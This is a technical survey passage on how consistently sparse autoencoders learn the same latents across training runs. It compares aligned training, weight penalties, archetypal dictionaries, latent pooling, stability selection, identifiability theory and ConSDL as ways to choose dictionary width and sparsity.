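Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, examine the inner product between each latent's encoder weights $e_j$ and its decoder column $w_j$. This product must be 1 if a single latent reconstructs an activation perfectly and there are no offsets. In ordinary SAEs, the product was close to 1 for many latents and close to zero for another large group. Latents with a higher product were more likely to have a close match in a larger dictionary, with a correlation of 0.65.

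Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every latent. The optimiser adjusts a free vector $a_j$, and the encoder weights are

$$e_j = a_j + \frac{1 - a_j^{\mathsf T} w_j}{\lVert w_j\rVert^2}\,w_j$$

The second term adds just enough of the decoder column to make $e_j^{\mathsf T} w_j = 1$. This constraint is less restrictive than making the encoder the transpose of the decoder, since $e_j$ can still have any component perpendicular to $w_j$. The constraint also makes flexibility easier to compare between ReLU SAEs, because each active latent adds exactly one degree of freedom under the earlier divergence formula.

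On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, aligned training improved reconstruction and reduced the share of dead latents from about 20 percent to almost zero in SAEs with 4,096 latents. In a test on Gemma with about 65,000 latents, runs were also more similar to each other throughout training. This is good evidence that freedom in the encoder contributes to instability, but it doesn't isolate the effect of encoder error, because the constraint also prevents latents from dying. On Gemma, however, ordinary SAEs did slightly better at removing an unwanted concept when L0 was about 110 or less.

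### Penalising the weights

Jedryszek and Crook add the squared size of the weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big)$$

When the decoder columns have a fixed length, only the penalty's encoder term has any effect. In tests on TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M, the share of live latents that met the strict matching rule rose from less than 2 percent without the penalty to about 35 percent with it.

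The penalty also left about 90 percent of the latents dead, with 1,699 alive at k = 40. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage shared, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar features, but they did not run that comparison.

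If they are right, the penalty is already a form of width selection, although the analyst sets its strength by hand instead of estimating it from the data. The strength they used also had a drawback, because 115 of the 300 sampled latents in the penalised SAE lacked a valid explanation. When they added a latent's direction to the model's activations to steer its text towards the latent's concept, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent with the penalty, but this counts only latents with a valid explanation. Counting the 115 as failures would reduce the second figure to 8 percent.

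*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives latents a fixed order and reports that they are more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs on two language models. Gerasimov and colleagues gave more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little, which made latents more stable, but the SAEs explained much less of the variance.

### Archetypal dictionaries and shared starting points

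In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel and colleagues restricted each decoder column to a weighted average of cluster centres, which they found by k-means clustering of the activations. A relaxed version let columns move a limited distance from these averages. They reported much more stable dictionaries for vision models.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that this stability came from the starting point. In every archetypal run, the decoder columns started at the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. The ordinary SAEs started from different random columns. To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the archetypal method, they also trained ordinary TopK SAEs from the shared cluster centres. The table gives the distance between dictionaries (one minus the average matched cosine) and the share of variance explained.

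| SAE | Distance, images | Variance, images | Distance, text | Variance, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When runs began from the same starting point, ordinary TopK SAEs were more similar to each other than archetypal SAEs were, and they reconstructed the activations better. In a separate test, Brzozowski and Chung started archetypal SAEs from different random columns. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a column to the nearest column in the other run had fallen from 0.88 to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. The archetypal runs still converged, but more slowly.

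The criticism of the original comparison is convincing, but the new experiments cover only one class of images and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about other benefits of archetypal SAEs, such as columns that are averages of real data. A shared start can also be useful, because it lets different teams obtain similar dictionaries and reuse each other's explanations. But it does this by steering every run towards one of the possible solutions, so agreement between runs does not show that the data favour that solution.

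### Pooling latents from several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues instead combine dictionaries that started independently. They pool the decoder columns from several runs and discard any column that has a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then keep the 16,384 columns that reappear in the most runs and initialize a new SAE with them, which they train on about 2 million more tokens.

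The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. With the same number of training tokens, starting from the columns that reappeared least often gave a worse result than starting from random columns. On SAEBench, the new SAE scored slightly higher than an ordinary one on sparse probing (0.673 against 0.656) and interpretability (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly lower on two tests of editing concepts.

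Independent runs found these latents, so their stability is more meaningful than that of latents from SAEs with a shared starting point. The main drawback is the extra training, although a modest number of runs was enough to remove most unstable latents. During the final training, some latents moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction. A dictionary made only of stable latents may therefore be slightly incomplete.

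### Nearly equal fit, different dictionaries

Song and colleagues found that SAE designs that reconstructed activations about equally well could differ substantially in how consistently their features reappeared across training runs. In the GPT-2 comparison, for instance, the TopK SAE with 80 active latents had about three times as many unstable latents as the JumpReLU SAE that explained the same share of the variance.

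Two such dictionaries would rarely have nearly equal likelihoods, because small differences in fit add up over all the tokens. Suppose two runs with the same settings leave 10.8 and 10.7 percent of the variance unexplained. By the formula used earlier for AIC and BIC, the second run's log likelihood is higher by 384 × ln(10.8/10.7), or about 3.6 nats per token. Over 500 million tokens, the difference is 1.8 billion nats, about seven times BIC's penalty for the entire dictionary of 16,384 latents. Dividing it by 100 to allow for dependence between tokens still leaves 18 million nats. The likelihood would therefore strongly favour the second run even if its only advantage were slightly luckier optimisation.

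Variation between training runs also limits how precisely a likelihood can determine the width. Under the scaling law, a gain of 1.8 billion nats equals the gain from adding about 1,400 latents to the dictionary of 16,384. If runs varied this much, an analyst with one run per width could not distinguish widths that differ by less than about 8 percent. The gain from doubling the width, estimated earlier at 30 nats per token, is well above this variation. Training several SAEs at each width would show how large the variation is.

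In principle, the marginal likelihood doesn't depend on a single training run, because it averages over all possible dictionaries of a given width. An approximation around one trained SAE misses the other solutions. Even the exact average would not identify a unique dictionary if activations were spread evenly within a subspace, because every rotation of the latents there would have the same likelihood. The data could then determine the subspace, and perhaps how many latents it needs, but not which latents to interpret.

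## Choosing settings by stability

Agreement between training runs depends on width and sparsity, so an analyst could choose the settings that give the most reproducible dictionary. Statisticians use repeated fitting to select variables in regression, and can limit the expected number of mistakes. Most of that guarantee does not hold for a learned dictionary, and the most stable settings may not be the best.

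### Stability selection

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) set out to reduce the number of irrelevant variables that the lasso selects. Their method runs the lasso on a random half of the observations and records which variables it selects. After about 100 repetitions, the method keeps every variable selected in at least a share π of the runs, where π is usually between 60 and 90 percent.

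In their main example, they used 115 samples to predict how much vitamin B2 a bacterium produces from the activity of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so any shuffled gene that was selected was a known mistake. With a cross-validated penalty, the lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often each was selected across the half-samples, the top four were all unshuffled.

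The method also limits the expected number of mistakes. Let p be the number of candidate variables, q the average number selected per half-sample, and V the number of irrelevant variables kept at the end. For π above one half,

$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

We can see why by repeatedly splitting the data into two non-overlapping halves. If an irrelevant variable has at most a q/p chance of being selected in one half, it has at most a (q/p)² chance of being selected in both. A variable selected in a share π of the halves must be selected in both halves of at least a share 2π − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an irrelevant variable meets this condition is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). There are at most p irrelevant variables, so the expected number selected by mistake is at most p times this bound. With π = 0.9 and a lasso that selects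 57 of 4,088 genes in each half, the expected number of mistakes is at most one.

The chance of q/p assumes that the selection of irrelevant variables is exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probabilities, and that the lasso favours relevant variables at least as much as random guessing would. The observations must also be independent. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not be exchangeable, but the bound held up well in their numerical examples. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that the tolerated number of mistakes can exceed one. For example, in a network of 160 genes, Meinshausen and Bühlmann allowed 30 wrong links among 12,720 possible ones.

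They let the lasso select too many variables and then keep only those that recur, rather than looking for the most stable penalty. This makes the exact penalty much less important.

### What fails when the variables are learned

The lasso chooses from a fixed list of genes, so each gene keeps its identity from one half-sample to the next. An SAE learns new latents in every run, so latents have to be matched across runs, usually by requiring their columns to have a cosine of at least 0.7. This rule can be inconsistent, because two columns that both match a third can be perpendicular to each other. A latent's recurrence rate therefore depends on which run the analyst starts from.

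The number of candidates, p, is also unclear. If p is the width and each run uses every latent, then q equals p and the bound exceeds the width, so it is uninformative. If p is the number of distinguishable directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is practically zero. A bound that low would be correct if false latents pointed in random directions, since two runs would almost never agree on one by chance. But when a false latent recurs, something in the data or the training method is probably causing every run to learn it. Exchangeability rules out such a shared cause, which makes it the least plausible assumption for an SAE.

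*Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Shah and Samworth, gives a later version of the bound that applies to variables a single fit rarely selects, instead of to "irrelevant" variables. According to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022), their bounds require neither exchangeability nor better-than-random selection. This follows from the argument about pairs. If a variable's chance of selection is at most θ, its chance of being selected in both halves is at most θ times its chance of being selected in a given half. The expected number of such variables kept is therefore at most θ/(2π − 1) times the expected number selected in a single fit.

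In the GPT-2 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 1,600 latents per dictionary reappeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs. If independent runs replace half-samples and π is 0.9, at most about 100 of these latents should pass the filter. The filter works for learned latents if the analyst can match them consistently, but it guarantees only that the latents it keeps are reproducible.

### New data or a new seed

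Meinshausen and Bühlmann's selection probability accounts for both the choice of half-sample and any randomness in the algorithm. For the lasso, nearly all the variation comes from the data, but most studies of SAE stability vary only the seed. In *Beyond SAEs*, for example, the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the data, but every run on a given language model uses the same 500 million tokens.

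Comparing runs trained on the same data can hide overfitting. In the earlier GPT-2 calculation, a latent with 50 firings learned a direction whose cosine with the true one was 0.66, but two runs on the same data could fit the same noise and agree almost perfectly. If each run instead saw a separate half of the data, the latent would have 25 firings in each half. Each learned direction would then have a cosine of 0.53 with the true one, and the two learned directions would have a cosine of only about 0.28 with each other. The latent would need roughly 150 firings in each half for them to reach a cosine of 0.7.

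A useful test should therefore change both the data and the seed. It should also keep each document whole, because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens, the full procedure's 100 runs on half the data take as much compute as 50 full runs, for every setting in the sweep. Shah and Samworth's bound holds even for a single pair of halves, but one pair gives only a very rough estimate of any particular latent's recurrence rate.

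### Choosing the number of components

Stability has a longer history as a way to choose the number of clusters. Meinshausen and Bühlmann cite consensus clustering, in which the analyst clusters many subsamples and looks for a number of clusters that gives similar groups each time.

A related method chooses the rank (the number of learned components) of a non-negative matrix factorisation. At each rank, the analyst runs the factorisation from many random starts and records how often each pair of observations has the same dominant component. Analysts usually choose the largest rank before agreement between runs starts to fall. This is close to the SAE problem, since the components are learned and only the random start changes between runs.

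The rule must choose the largest stable rank because the most stable one may be trivial. If the data contain three groups, two of them close together, both two and three clusters may reappear every time, and a single cluster always does. If agreement declines gradually as the rank increases, there is no clear cutoff.

### The argument for consistency

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on consistency, argues that researchers should treat agreement between runs as an essential test of an SAE. Explaining latents takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the explanations only if the latents reappear in other runs. Consistency also matters when someone trains an SAE on private data, because outsiders cannot check the latents against that data.

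To check that similar columns also have similar meanings, the study had a language model rate the similarity of the explanations for matched latents from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs with a cosine of about 0.1, which supports using cosines to compare runs.

Some researchers reply that an SAE can be a useful decomposition even if it is one of many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, takes a middle position, recommending that researchers report stability across seeds and describe SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

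Song and colleagues propose using consistency to choose k. They argue that an SAE has many equally good ways to choose latents if k is too large, and represents concepts inconsistently if k is too small, so agreement between runs should peak at the right k. This is plausible when the data come from a sparse dictionary, but it needs testing on real activations.

### What identifiability theory requires

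*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* defines an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Runs that learn the same dictionary can still produce different codes. For example, if every run learns columns for "blue", "square" and "blue square", one encoder could represent a blue square with one latent and another could use two, and both would give the same reconstruction.

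To rule this out, the theory requires columns that are distinct enough in the combinations that occur. Take two random tokens, let S be the set of latents active on either, and let $D_S$ contain their columns. For some small δ, every vector of strengths v must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2 \le \lVert D_S v\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The three columns in the example fail because some combination of them cancels out exactly. The theorem also requires a small reconstruction error on almost every activation, enough variation in the strengths of active latents, and enough variety in which latents occur together. Under these conditions, the differences between runs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

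Increasing k makes one condition easier to meet and another harder, because it lowers the error but puts more columns into S. For 2k columns in random directions, the mean squared difference between the eigenvalues of $D_S^{\mathsf T}D_S$ and 1 is about (2k − 1)/d. With d = 768, this is 0.10 at k = 40 and 0.52 at k = 200. The measured value for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M with k = 40 was 0.18, so its columns overlapped more than random ones would. The theorem gives no rule for balancing this overlap against the error, so it does not determine k.

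The experiments show a similar conflict. On Pythia-160M, replacing TopK with a version that has a multistep encoder lowered the reconstruction error from 0.166 to 0.148. But the average cosine between dictionaries fell from 0.813 to 0.797, and the overlap between the active latents of two runs fell from 0.398 to 0.375. A version of TopK that allows negative strengths had a higher error, 0.177, but its average cosine was 0.873 and its overlap was 0.631.

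### ConSDL and the encoder gap

*Beyond SAEs*, from October 2026, attributes part of the inconsistency to encoders that compute codes in one pass. Its method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each activation, it solves the L1-penalised problem with the current dictionary, then re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty. It then updates the dictionary while holding those codes fixed. Another penalty discourages latents that are active together from becoming near copies of each other.

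On synthetic data, the encoder of a ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents produced worse codes than its dictionary allowed. Replacing them with optimised codes, with the dictionary kept fixed, raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE with 9,216 latents that had not learned the true dictionary, the correlation stayed at 0.05. Optimising the codes after training cannot fix a bad dictionary, but using optimised codes throughout training might prevent one.

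The team then tried 16 synthetic settings, combining four widths with four degrees of inequality between feature frequencies. ConSDL's columns had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with the true columns in every setting. In the hardest setting, the six SAE designs scored between 0.17 and 0.36.

On two vision models and two language models, ConSDL improved agreement between dictionaries by 17.6 percent and agreement between codes by 35.9 percent, relative to the average of the six SAE designs. The gains over the strongest competitor on each measure were 1.9 and 13.3 percent. The comparison slightly favours ConSDL and the ReLU SAE, because their penalties were chosen partly by dictionary agreement. At the largest width on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about ten times as long to train as TopK.

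Across the synthetic experiments, agreement between runs was correlated with recovery of the truth, at 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for codes. A simple calculation explains part of this. If matching columns from two runs each have a cosine c with the true column, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is c². With 6,144 equally common features, TopK's columns had an average cosine of 0.81 with the true ones, which predicts an agreement of 0.66 between runs. The measured agreement was 0.67.

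MP-SAE selects latents one at a time to match what remains of the activation. In nine of the 16 settings, its columns had an average cosine of 0.50 to 0.64 with those from other runs but only 0.18 to 0.25 with the true ones. Unrelated errors cannot make two runs agree with each other more than they agree with the truth, so the errors must have been largely shared. Comparing the codes revealed the failure, since their correlation between runs was at most 0.12. An analyst should therefore compare codes as well as columns.

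The correlations are still weak support for a selection rule. Every synthetic dictionary had the correct width, and the team tuned the sparsity separately for each setting. A selection rule has to compare right and wrong settings on the same data, which the experiments didn't test because they compared methods on problems of varying difficulty.

### What a stability rule would choose

The results on real activations come closer to such a test because they cover three widths and three values of L0. The table gives the average cosine between matched columns for TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and on CLIP, a vision model.

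| Width | GPT-2, L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 | CLIP, L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 6,144 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 12,288 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

On both models, the most consistent dictionary is the narrowest one with the fewest active latents. The same is true for the other vision model and for Pythia-160M. Because the most consistent setting is at a corner of the grid on all four models, it is probably not an optimum, and a grid that included smaller settings might give a smaller result. An L0 of 32 is also far below the values of around 200 that did well on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's scores for Gemma.

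The peak that Song and colleagues predict does appear for CLIP at the two larger widths, where an L0 of 64 is best. But the preferred L0 also depends on the SAE design. For ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with 12,288 latents, agreement rises from 0.42 to 0.84 as L0 goes from about 30 to 133. At an L0 of about 30, 7,243 latents were dead, so the low agreement there mainly reflects failed training. With ConSDL on GPT-2, agreement stays between 0.89 and 0.90 at the two smaller widths regardless of L0, so the rule gives almost no basis for choosing L0 there.

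Counting consistent latents instead of averaging their similarity leads to the opposite choice of width. On CLIP, ConSDL found more latents with an average cosine above 0.7 each time the dictionary grew, so maximising their number would mean choosing the widest dictionary. For several other designs, the count grew slowly or levelled off. This probably reflects the training method more than the true width, because ConSDL kept finding more consistent latents in the same activations.

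Duplicate latents can also inflate the agreement score. On CLIP, ConSDL's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85 when its penalty on near copies was removed. But 41 percent of the latents were then redundant at a cosine threshold of 0.6, and removing them lowered the agreement to 0.78.

### Stable but wrong, unstable but right

A dictionary with a single latent would probably learn the same dominant direction in every run. It would be almost perfectly stable but would give the analyst very little information. Any rule based on average agreement therefore needs another requirement to exclude such dictionaries.

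A bias that every run shares is harder to detect. In the earlier example with features A and B, an SAE with too low an L0 puts half as much of B as of A into A's column. The data determine this amount, so the error should be the same in every run. The column has a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction of A but close to 1 with the matching column in another run. Using more seeds or more data would not correct the error and would make the wrong latent look more reliable.

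Meinshausen and Bühlmann faced a similar problem with the lasso, which can repeatedly select an irrelevant variable that is correlated with relevant ones. Their randomised lasso randomly increases each variable's penalty in each fit, so that the irrelevant variable is no longer selected every time. In the vitamin example, this put all six genuine genes ahead of every shuffled one. An analyst could similarly vary L0 between SAE runs. The amount of mixing depends on L0, so a mixed latent should change direction more than a clean one. This idea is untested, and it would not detect composites that are stable over the whole range of L0.

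Conversely, valid latents look unstable in the earlier case of features that fill a subspace evenly. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's definition already allows for groups, since the analyst can measure how often at least one variable from a set is selected. The equivalent for an SAE is to measure how much of the squared length of one run's columns lies in the subspace found by another run. In a 768-dimensional space, a random 20-dimensional subspace contains on average only 2.6 percent of a column's squared length, so high agreement would be strong evidence. A random 450-dimensional subspace contains 59 percent on average, so the same agreement would be weaker evidence.

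*Beyond SAEs* also compares groups of latents, by clustering the columns from each CLIP run and scoring how well the cluster centres agree between runs. A score of 1 means that two runs agree as well as two clusterings of the same dictionary. ConSDL scored 1 with 192 latents per cluster and 0.88 with three per cluster. The broad structure is therefore more reproducible than the details, though averaging over larger clusters would tend to produce this pattern anyway.

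### Combining stability with fit

The simplest way to exclude trivial dictionaries is to set a minimum fit and choose the most stable SAE that meets it. Applying this rule to the nine TopK SAEs on GPT-2 gives the following choices:

| Minimum variance explained | Width chosen | L0 chosen | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 3,072 | 32 | 0.83 |
| 0.91 | 6,144 | 32 | 0.82 |
| 0.92 | 3,072 or 12,288 | 64 or 32 | 0.80 |
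| 0.93 | 6,144 | 64 | 0.78 |
| 0.94 | 12,288 | 64 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 6,144 | 128 | 0.72 |

Stability helps here in choosing between SAEs that fit about equally well. At a required fit of 0.94, for example, the dictionary with 12,288 latents and an L0 of 64 is more consistent than the one with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 128, which has a consistency of 0.71. But the selected SAE changes at every step in the required fit, and at 0.92 two widths that differ by a factor of four are tied. Agreement between codes would break the tie in favour of the narrower dictionary, which scores 0.78 against 0.73.

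The analyst still has to choose the minimum fit. They cannot base it on the variation between runs, because doubling the width improves the likelihood by far more than a favorable random start does. A limit on how much the reconstruction may worsen the language model's predictions would be easier to justify, although the analyst would still have to choose that limit.

Recurrence could also serve as a filter, which would follow stability selection more closely. The analyst would train several deliberately wide SAEs on different documents and from different seeds, then keep the latents that recur, comparing groups of latents when individual ones do not match. The analyst would then check held-out fit to see whether the filter had removed anything important. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* similarly combines stability with a loss for ordinary variable selection. Gerasimov and colleagues built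 an SAE from recurring latents but fixed its width at 16,384. A natural next experiment would be to let the number of surviving latents determine the width.
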